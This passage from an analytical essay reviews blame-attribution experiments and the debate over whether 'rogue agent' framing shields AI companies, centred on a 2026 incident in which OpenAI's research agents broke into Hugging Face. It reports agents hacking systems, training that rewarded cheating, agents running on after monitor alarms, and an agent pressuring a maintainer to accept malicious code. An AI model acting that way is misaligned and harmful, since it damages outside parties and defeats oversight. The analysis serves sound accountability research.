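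The study that includes a developer comes closest to the dispute about AI companies. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and kept the answers of 159. In one version, Brown orders the hack. In this version, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other version, the AI chooses to hack the bank, and the developer had not done enough security testing.

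Participants blamed the AI 19 points more when it had made the decision itself, but they did not blame the developer less. The developer's blame rating was 82 in that version and 78 when Brown gave the order, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of the developer as a cause were just as close. By a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, making the AI more independent probably changed the developer's blame rating by somewhere between a 4-point fall and a 13-point rise, so a large net fall is unlikely.

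This comparison does not rule out displacement, because the people in the two versions also behaved differently. A developer that ignores its own test results has arguably done something worse than one that tests too little. Participants noticed this difference and rated the harm as much more foreseeable for the developer that had the results (81 versus 62). But that version also had a criminal user, Brown, who could draw blame away from the developer. If Brown's crime reduced the blame on the developer in one version and the AI's independence reduced it in the other, the two effects could have cancelled out.

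Adding the developer to the story lowered the blame on Brown. When he only asked for money, his blame rating was 50 if the story had no developer and 36 if it had a negligent one. His rating as a cause fell from 51 to 38. These drops are surprising because the longer story also said that he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which gave participants another reason to blame him.

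The fall in Brown's blame rating is only just statistically significant, and comes from comparing two separate groups of participants. The AI's blame rating was about 5 points lower with the developer present, a change too small to be reliable, and the analysis found no reliable difference between its fall and Brown's. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a negligent developer lowers the blame on a user, but weaker for Carro and Lagnado's claim that a new human actor affects judgements only of other humans.

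The last study contains the best evidence of blame moving from a person to a machine. It describes the AI as two components, a language model that makes the plan and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. Brown still did nothing more than ask for money, but his blame fell from 50 to 28 and his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. The story left out his political campaign, but that probably does not explain the fall, since the first study did not mention it either and he got 45 there.

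Participants seem to have blamed the man less when the machinery he used was described more fully, even though they were free to give everybody a high rating. The extra detail may have made the hack look more like the product of a complicated system and less like a result of his request. No developer appeared in this story, so it is unclear whether a fuller description would also reduce the blame placed on a company. It might well not if the company made both components, because naming more of its products would give people more reasons to think of it.

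Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants kept blaming people even when the AI had the leading role. The results are evidence against a prediction that the public will let developers off. But Matthias's argument was about whether such blame is fair, which a survey cannot show. The developers in these stories were also careless, so anyone would agree that somebody was at fault.

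### Giving the AI a personality

People may blame an AI more readily if it seems to have a mind. *Anthropomorphism*, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human, has affected blame in experiments with robots. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes one in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

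Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether others get less blame when people blame an AI, measuring blame both as shares and as ratings. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories inspired by real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI about 8 per cent on average.

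Participants who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of perceived mind gave it about 4 percentage points more of the blame and the company 3 points less. But the shares had to add up to 100, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for others. People who see minds in machines may also differ from other people in ways that affect what they think of companies.

The second study avoided both problems. Joo told some participants that the AI in charge of distributing a university's COVID-19 vaccines was called Tay, was a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking, and had a dog. Other participants read about the same system without these details. A second pair of stories was about the censorship of important news. All participants rated each party separately from 1 to 7.

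The personal details about Tay raised the blame on the AI from 2.36 to 3.03 without lowering the blame on the company. Blame on the company went from 5.63 to 6.04, a rise too small to be statistically significant, and blame on the programmer also rose slightly.

Joo's third study again measured shares of responsibility. In its scenario, an AI shows violent videos to young children. For half of the 101 participants, the AI was named Tony and described as making intentional decisions and playing the guitar. Participants gave Tony 10.2 per cent of the responsibility and the unnamed AI 5.8 per cent. The company's share was 23.2 per cent with Tony and 29.5 per cent with the unnamed AI. Joo cautiously treats the company's lower share as a sign of "moral scapegoating", since participants still gave the company more than twice as much responsibility as Tony.

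The statistical evidence is weak. The *p*-value was 0.045, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the test counted only changes in the expected direction. A test that allowed for changes in either direction would have given about 0.09. Joo also had not predicted which of the people involved would lose blame, so there were several chances of finding one who did. The AI received only part of the responsibility the company lost. The programmer's share rose by nearly 3 percentage points, so some of the responsibility may have moved from the company to a person.

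Overall, the company lost blame when participants divided it into shares but not when they gave ratings. We would expect this if the loss arose because shares must add up to a fixed total, but we can't be sure, because the studies also used different stories. A better test would give everyone the same story and randomly assign them to answer in shares or ratings. Joo similarly warns that the findings are sensitive to how researchers measure blame.

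### Changing the wording

Critics of news coverage of AI agents object, for example, to sentences in which the agents "escape" or "decide" and no company is mentioned. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" puts ChatGPT in a role that normally belongs to an intentional speaker. They add that such grammar may not cause anthropomorphism by itself but could strengthen it.

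In the best-known experiment on grammar and blame, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) asked people to read about an accident in which a Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin and a tablecloth catches fire. Some read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". Readers of the second version could still infer that she knocked the candle over, but readers of the first blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, report that another team has since replicated the result.

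The difference in blame here comes almost entirely from the wording, since both groups could work out the same facts. It shows that leaving a person out of a sentence can reduce the blame on that person, but not that the candle received the blame instead. *Agents and Patients in Physical Settings* raises the possibility that people see a thing as slightly more of a cause when it is the subject of a sentence, as in "the glass broke". Few people would then blame the glass, but critics worry about AI agents because people could more plausibly blame them.

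Petersen and Almor had students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice puts several people in hospital and kills one. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a home cure. In the instrument version, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.". The 122 students whose answers counted rated the AI, the company and the patients separately on a scale from 1 to 100.

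Petersen and Almor concluded that the agentive wording led students to hold the company less responsible, regardless of their experience with AI. But the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agentive version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3). They regard averages as uninformative here because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100, but the median ratings were also nearly the same, at 72 and 71.

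The conclusion comes from a regression, a statistical model of how several factors together predict the ratings. The model allowed the effect of the wording to vary with a student's experience of AI, so its figure for the wording describes people at one particular level of experience and may not hold for the whole group. The wording may have had a real effect on some of the students, but the result is weak support for the claim that agentive wording helps companies in general. Most of the students also had very little experience of AI.

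The two versions also differed in more than grammar. Only the agentive one called the advice an "error", and only the instrument one said that the AI relied on "the company's data". Both named the company and said that families were preparing to sue it, whereas the sentence about the candle leaves out Mrs Smith. Naming the company in both versions could be why the wording made so little difference. A headline such as "AI agents hack startup", which leaves out who was running the agents, would be closer to the candle sentence and to what the critics have in mind.

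Wording seems to affect how people assign praise. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that describing an AI as an agent rather than a tool changed how human-like it seemed to people and how they allocated responsibility and credit for the art. Blame may not work the same way. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for good content if the AI had learned from the users' own earlier work. When the content was harmful, this training made no significant difference to how much participants blamed users, with a partial exception in China.

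### Taking the AI off the verdict form

Courts have to decide what to do with blame that jurors want to place on an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 American mock jurors, who each judged two of four stories. The stories involved scammers who clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with kidney problems who follows an AI's weight-loss plan, a confidential manuscript that leaks after an editor gives it to an AI, and an AI that deletes a business's data.

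The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault covering lack of care, factual cause and foreseeability. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, the company that puts the system into service. Afterwards, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 per cent again among the other three.

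Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One gave 65 per cent of the fault to the AI that deleted the data, because it had not checked with anyone first, and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI in the manuscript story 20 per cent, and said the share was no larger because teaching the AI to keep secrets was the deployer's job. The first answer looks like blame displaced from the company onto the AI, while the second looks like a juror treating the AI's failure as evidence against the company.

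Whether a juror assigned the AI any fault was only weakly correlated with how much of a mind the juror saw in AI systems. The correlation was about 0.1, and the true value could be zero. This differs from the pattern in Joo's studies, though Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems people use every day, not the one in the story.

When the jurors could no longer blame the AI, they had to assign its share of the blame elsewhere. Three of them had given identical first answers to the manuscript story, but each reassigned that share differently.

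| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror gives the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | excluded |
| One juror increases every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | excluded |
| One juror cuts the deployer's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | excluded |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that shifts from the AI to someone other than the deployer. They measure it in two ways. For the absolute measure, they assume that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer takes over an employee's. By that standard, the juror who ended with 25/30/45 moved 15 points to the victim and 10 to the user. Those 25 points are more than the AI's original share because the deployer also lost 10 points.

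The proportional measure is less demanding. It divides each original share by 0.85, the fraction left after removing the AI's 15 per cent, which gives about 12/47/41. By this measure, the same juror gave the victim 13 points too many, the user 4 too many and the deployer 17 too few. The juror who increased every share in proportion counts as leaking blame on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one.

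The main result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of their answers. On the absolute measure, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of these, or 73 per cent. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of the 95 answers where it could be calculated, or 27 per cent. The larger figure mostly shows that people do not automatically treat an AI's fault as its deployer's. That will trouble anyone who thinks they should, but a juror who only scales up the remaining shares has not become more lenient towards the company relative to the other parties.

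Even the 27 per cent may overstate displacement, because people sometimes change their minds when asked a question twice. The jurors could see their earlier answers, so forgetting does not explain the changes, but a juror might have reconsidered the victim's conduct for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The experiment also had no comparison group that was never offered the AI as a party, so the published results can't show whether the offer reduced the deployer's final share of the blame. Suppose that jurors who were first offered the AI ended up giving the deployer in the manuscript story 40 per cent on average. If the comparison group would have given it 50 per cent, the offer reduced the deployer's share by 10 points. If that group would also have given it 40 per cent, the offer had no effect on the final share.

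Another finding is hard to interpret for the same reason. Jurors gave the AI some fault in nearly 40 per cent of their answers to the two stories in which the deployer had contributed to the harm, but in only 10 to 16 per cent of their answers where it had not. Perhaps people associate an AI's fault with its deployer's, or perhaps they blame the AI in just those cases where they would otherwise have blamed the deployer.

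If this shift in blame is real, it costs victims money. Suppose the loss in the manuscript story is $100,000, and the court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. A victim with 10 per cent of the fault can recover $90,000, and one with 25 per cent can recover $75,000. If each defendant pays only for its own share, the deployer owes $55,000 under the first juror's second answer and $30,000 under the third's. The user owes the rest, but may not be able to pay it. In states that still bar compensation for victims with any fault, a blameless victim would recover nothing if jurors shifted even a small share of the blame to them.

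Nguyen and colleagues suggest that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full $75,000 from either of them. That would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not in the 23 answers in which it shifted only to the victim. Real jurors also deliberate and hear lawyers for both sides, and a good lawyer for the victim would presumably point out that the deployer chose to put the AI into service.

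### The moral crumple zone

Blaming an AI's user rather than its deployer resembles what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even though that person may have had little control over it, while the system and the company behind it receive comparatively little blame.

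Nguyen and colleagues make the connection to Elish themselves. In their experiment, the user gained blame in 48 of the 97 answers on the absolute measure and 16 of 95 on the proportional one. Victims gained blame almost as often, which fits the crumple zone less well because a victim may not have been operating anything.

Experiments on cars have produced mixed results. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver share control and both make a mistake, people reduce the blame on the automated one, which supports Elish because the human is left with a larger share. But Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations they tested. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* found that British participants blamed users more for harmful content if they had used a language model than if they had written it unaided.

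People may also judge differently when asked who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. A person can think a user behaved foolishly and still want the company to cover the loss.

The crumple zone complicates the worry about blame displacement, because a company can benefit even if nobody ends up blaming its AI. In its defence in the *Raine* case, for example, OpenAI points to the user. Carro and Lagnado's study suggests a partial remedy. When they added a developer to their story, participants blamed Henry Brown less once they knew that the developer had failed to test its system. If that result holds outside the laboratory, users are most exposed to blame when the public doesn't know what the company did.

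No outside user was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so any "moral crumple zone" (a person blamed for a failure they had little control over) would have to be inside the company. The easiest people to blame would be those nearest to the agents, the staff who restarted the evaluations without knowing about the earlier warning signs. An investigator who blamed only them would miss the people who should have made sure the staff knew about those signs.

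## Whether attention to machine goals crowds out accountability

The participants in those experiments got the facts about the company in a paragraph or two. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to find such facts, and may run out of time, money or interest first. The question of who is accountable can therefore go unanswered even if nobody blames a company less because of its AI. Critics often mean this kind of crowding out when they call talk of "rogue" agents a distraction.

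### How a question goes unanswered

Critics argue that questions about a machine's goals crowd out questions about accountability because time and money are limited. A reporter has a day to write a story, a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and a university laboratory can fund only some projects. Whoever holds the records or pays for the research has more influence than others over how that time and money are used. If AI companies hold the records and benefit when people ask about a powerful machine, people will tend to ask about the machine. Questions about the company's responsibility can then go unasked for lack of time, without anyone having to claim that the company is innocent.

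In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how this can happen without anyone lying. A bank clerk tells a customer that an error was the computer's fault. The customer now has an explanation, which may be true, and asks nothing more. Nissenbaum thought that once people have one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate or ignore the part that humans played in it. She called this using the computer as a scapegoat. It differs from blame displacement because the customer stops asking questions without deciding that the bank is innocent.

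Newspapers can have a similar effect on a whole electorate. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared their answers with how much coverage local news sources gave each issue. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported a near-perfect correlation of about 0.97. They concluded that the press influences which issues people think about, whether or not it changes their opinions on those issues. The correlation doesn't prove that coverage shaped voters' priorities, since editors may partly have followed their readers. But if coverage does shape priorities, a summer of headlines about what OpenAI's agents wanted could make that seem the important issue, without improving anyone's opinion of OpenAI.

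Crowding out can also happen in research. Scott Frickel and colleagues (2010) used the term "undone science" for research that is unfunded or ignored even though social movements or civil-society groups think it worth doing. Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that academics increasingly depend on private companies for access to the best models, computing power and important datasets. A company could let researchers read thousands of its agents' messages but refuse to show them the emails in which managers discussed whether to stop a test. Researchers would then publish papers based on the messages, while research on the managers would remain undone.

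The public record of the Hugging Face incident gives this part of the argument some support. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues note that nearly everything known about it comes from four sources. Two are from OpenAI (its report and a conference talk by its researchers), and the others are Hugging Face's account and the outside reviewers' analysis. The reviewers did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the subject a critic of the company would most want covered.

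### What the critics said in 2026

Heidy Khlaaf, who works at the AI Now Institute and used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI, made the argument about the break-in most directly. In an interview that the AI Now Institute publicised, she said that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She called the claim that the models had intentions "a convenient framing", because it lets OpenAI escape responsibility while presenting its models as extremely powerful. Khlaaf thinks that OpenAI's excuse therefore also promotes its product.

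Klonick found the same double benefit in OpenAI's July announcement, writing that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She noted that even the repairs had a commercial side, since OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected customers access to its models for defence. Hannes Cools had complained in July about talk of agents acting on their own, and Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, gave a reason why such talk spreads. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he summarised the companies' message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model", and said it works because journalists are on deadline. Press releases can set the news agenda this way without any plot, when a reporter has little time and only one document to read.

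The argument grew after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the August reports as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", with agents he called Philip and Alexander. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* describes the dispute that followed as a battlefield over language, where word choice can shift responsibility from a company to its AI. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the economist Christian Catalini objected that Patel's style directs attention to "the wrong problem and the wrong solution". Catalini sees the right problem as AI laboratories being in a race that security work slows down. The neuroscientist Anil Seth worried that Patel would distract people from lax containment.

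Patel replied that he could not make sense of the agents' behaviour without words such as "motivation" and "collaboration". This is a fair defence of asking what the agents were doing, but it doesn't answer Catalini's complaint about what readers would fail to ask afterwards. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (The Korea Times, 2026), the columnist Parmy Olson observed that two reports, totalling nearly 130 pages, had already tried to explain the incident when Patel's essay appeared. She also stressed that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act. Anyone could have read about those signs in the August reports, but many more people will read Patel's essay about Philip and Alexander than the reports.

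The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* claims that the more people talk about what AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. It calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", using the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass responsibility along until no one holds it.

"Accountability laundering", one of the critics' favourite phrases, describes a different cause. Kamal Ahmed quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on it in a Fortune column about the "going rogue" language. Crawford was describing how people avoid responsibility when the designer, the company that deploys the system, the business customer and the user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Nissenbaum had also listed this as a barrier to accountability, under the name "many hands". It could happen just as easily if nobody ever mentioned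 a machine's goals, so an unanswered accountability question does not prove that talk about machines crowded it out.

The critics have identified a motive and a plausible mechanism, but so far they have mostly discussed wording. To show that anyone asked fewer questions about OpenAI as a result, they would need a count of stories, hearings or research projects.

### Whether the company gains

Platformer accepts that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' capability, but doubts that this outweighs the harm of having a model that cannot be controlled and might attack other companies. It also calls the claim that OpenAI staged the attack for publicity ridiculous. Häggström and Klonick agree that the attack was not staged, so there is less disagreement than there appears to be. Platformer compares the incident with no incident at all, which OpenAI would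 have preferred, whereas Klonick compares two descriptions of an incident that has already happened. Once the break-in was public, it was better for OpenAI that customers hear "our models are astonishingly capable" than "our test laboratory was badly run". Klonick quotes Jake Williams, a security specialist, who asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data if the second description was right.

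Describing an AI system as powerful is less useful to a company in court, because if it advertised agents that can get around any obstacle, the claimant's lawyers can use that as evidence of what it expected the agents to do. The company's marketing and legal departments may therefore want to tell different stories, and critics are only partly right that AI companies gain from talk about powerful machines. Their claim is most convincing in the first weeks after an incident, when sales and share prices matter and a trial is still far off.

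Klonick's more worrying claim is that if Congress settles on a kill switch, the mistake will last. She compares it to the law that filled the web with cookie notices, which few people think is effective but which is very hard to replace. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them, Ted Lieu, explained that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". But by Klonick's description, the bill would also make large AI companies report safety incidents, which is one of the four remedies she recommends. The other three, independent audits, liability to third parties and security standards for internal tests, do not appear in her account of the bill. Concern about rogue AI therefore seems to have helped advance part of the accountability agenda, but not the rest.

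### An experiment on distraction

The best-known test of the distraction claim predates the break-ins. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

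Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks and immediate harms on whether AI could cause each harm, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter. If alarming stories about the future distract people from immediate harms, those who read the stories should have rated those harms lower.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
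|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a study with that many tests will produce some striking results by luck. The adjusted *p*-values account for this. Only one result in the table is clearly distinguishable from zero, and it goes against the critics. In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

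The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. This might happen because losing a job seems less serious compared with the end of the world. But the third study had more participants and found no such fall. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe in both studies that measured it, but they didn't consistently lower concern about anything else.

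This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about another. But the critics' argument is mostly about the limited time and money available for acting on those worries. An AI company changes its behaviour because of lawsuits, regulations and lost customers, and public concern puts pressure on it only when somebody spends time and money turning that concern into one of these.

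Suppose voters in one district rate their concern about AI companies escaping responsibility at 8 out of 10. After a month of news about rogue agents, they still rate it at 8, while their concern about rogue agents has risen from 4 to 6. A survey would show no sign that the news had distracted them from accountability. But most people rarely write to their senator, and when they do, they write about whatever is in the news. If 60 letters a month had asked for liability laws, and now 20 ask for liability laws and 70 ask for an off switch, the pressure for liability laws has fallen by two-thirds, although nobody cares about them any less. These numbers are invented, and the effect could as easily go the other way if the news brought in 90 new letters asking for both.

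Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, like separate ratings of blame, have no fixed total, so one can rise without another falling. A measure that forces people to choose would be a better test of crowding out. They asked participants to rank risks, and in the earlier studies they also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers come closer to measuring public pressure, but the main text of their article gives results only for the ratings.

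Hoes and Gilardi's study also differs in subject, because it compared future catastrophes with present harms, while the dispute about Hugging Face concerns two questions about one present harm. A closer test would give all readers the same report of the break-in, add several paragraphs about the agents' goals for half of them, and ask each reader to choose three questions for a Senate committee to put to OpenAI. If readers of the longer version chose fewer questions about management, that would be direct evidence for the critics' claim.

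Hoes's own claim is more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire and colleagues read the result similarly. They think it is evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make harms that researchers have already documented less visible.

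### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Between March and May 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Critics predicted that other problems would get less attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that stressing hypothetical dangers over existing harms diverts money and legislators' attention.

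Foundation money did not obviously move away from work on AI's current harms after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $570,000 for five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. The same foundation raised its funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which has similar concerns, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so those made in August may partly reflect opinions from before the warnings. But in November, after half a year in which they could have changed their priorities, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

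Public attention did not obviously shift away from present harms either. People searched Google for "AI ethics", algorithmic bias and copyright more often after spring 2023 than in the months before it, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive".

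The clearest sign of crowding out came from the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work. We would also expect crowding out at a summit, because the number of sessions is fixed and an extra one on catastrophe means one fewer on something else.

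*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate concerns has not decreased and in some cases has grown. This reply is weaker than it sounds because ChatGPT had increased interest in every kind of question about AI. If newspapers ran 100 articles on biased AI one year and 120 the next, but would have run 150 without the stories about extinction, then those stories crowded out 30 articles even though the total rose. Nobody can observe how many articles would have run without the extinction stories. The indicators from 2023 do show that any crowding out was too small to cancel the general growth of interest, which rules out the more dramatic predictions.

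They were enough to persuade at least one prominent critic. Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who doubted that the July agents had persistent goals of their own, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had worried about alliances of campaigners as well as individual opinions. But he thought that since the executive order, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

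### Two research communities

Broadly, people who study AI safety ask why a system pursued the wrong objective, and people who study AI ethics ask whose interests a system serves and who must answer for it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to select the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. These similar counts suggest that neither field has crowded the other out of these conferences to any great extent.

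Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. This figure needs some care because the figures for the individual camps are lower, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, and an overall figure cannot normally be higher than all the figures that go into it. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record, and Roytburg and Miller probably counted these mixed authors differently across the three figures.

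Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the camps depends on very few people. In a network that links every pair of co-authors, the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety researchers and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller kept the links and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the routes. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way academics collaborate in general, with a few very prolific people in the middle, and only a little from a divide between the camps.

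The share of safety–ethics pairs that are connected at all is a better sign of a real divide. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The separation is modest, and the measure leaves out preprints and company reports, where AI companies publish much of their safety work.

However, two research communities can work separately without competing, unless they draw on the same limited resources. Roytburg and Miller describe the claim that safety research takes talent, funding and attention from present harms, but they decline to judge it, and a map of co-authors cannot settle it because it contains no budgets. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), based on 3,555 papers, goes further and argues that the divide influences which risks governments and companies prioritize. It also identifies several research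 problems that the two communities share.

The more likely harm from the divide is that people on one side don't learn what the other side has found. A safety researcher who discovers that training has rewarded cheating may not know anyone who can explain what that means for a negligence case, and a lawyer who needs to know what a developer should have expected may not know whom to ask. Both questions then get worse answers than they could have, though not because one has crowded out the other.

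### The same accusation in reverse

Some people who take the agents' behaviour seriously think the critics are the ones causing a distraction. Platformer's author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected the replies he got after posting about OpenAI's models. Some said the attack was marketing, others that agents have no agency, so there was nothing to worry about, and others that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. He called such arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI". Häggström got a similar reaction from an academic computer scientist who defended the theory that the attack was a publicity stunt. He suspects that people who are sure agents cannot act outside their users' intentions would sooner believe in a lie than change their minds.

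Nissenbaum's mechanism can work in this direction too. Someone who hears that OpenAI left a door open has an explanation, perhaps a true one, and may stop asking questions. Klonick ended her essay by saying Congress should regulate the door. But whoever writes the regulation has to decide how strong the door should be, which depends on how hard the agents push and what they are trying to reach. A rule based on the agents of July 2026 could be out of date within a year.

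Assuming that people told an agent to do what it did can also lead an investigator to search the records for an instruction that nobody gave. Seth made this assumption on the BBC when he said that in Anthropic's case the agents were doing exactly what human beings had told them to do. The Fortune column that quotes him also describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on an Anthropic model invented online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute said this happened "without specific prompting".

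Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues come close to the same assumption when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is true in the sense that humans built and trained the model, but it doesn't identify which decision produced the cheating. OpenAI found that out, at least in part, by studying what its models did and tracing the cheating back to training. If investigators had ignored the models' behaviour because they saw it as an excuse for the company, they would have missed a fact that counts against the company.

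Their own paper shows how the two inquiries can help each other. They used OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct 64 days of failures. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and researchers traced the activity to the agents' message board, but staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after it had traced the break-in to them, and it found a last one still running on 29 July. Much of this came to light because people wanted to know what the agents had been doing. Logs of an agent's progress also record who received a warning about it and when.

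There are more general reasons to expect that attention to either concern increases attention to the other. Learning that a product is dangerous in one way seldom makes people think it safer in other ways. Many remedies also address both concerns. A monitor that can halt a test, for example, protects outsiders whether the trouble comes from a strange goal or a lazy engineer. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* takes reports of a swarm of agents as seriously as any safety researcher could want, and concludes, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". McCabe reported in October 2026 that an unlikely coalition had formed behind the idea that AI companies should be legally responsible when their systems go rogue. Stories about rogue agents had been in the news for three months by then, and the coalition should have been shrinking if they had been crowding out the accountability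 question altogether.

The exceptions are cases where room is limited, such as the round tables at the British summit or a bill that can pass only if it is short, and investigations with a deadline, where the order of the questions matters. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues ask investigators to begin with the companies' decisions and conduct. This is sensible for an agency that can compel people to hand over documents. OpenAI already has a reason to study why its agents misbehave, because it wants to sell agents that don't, but it has little reason to volunteer the messages in which its staff decided to carry on. The agency would still need someone who can read the agents' transcripts, or it would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what those staff could have known.

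## Who investigated what after the 2026 incidents

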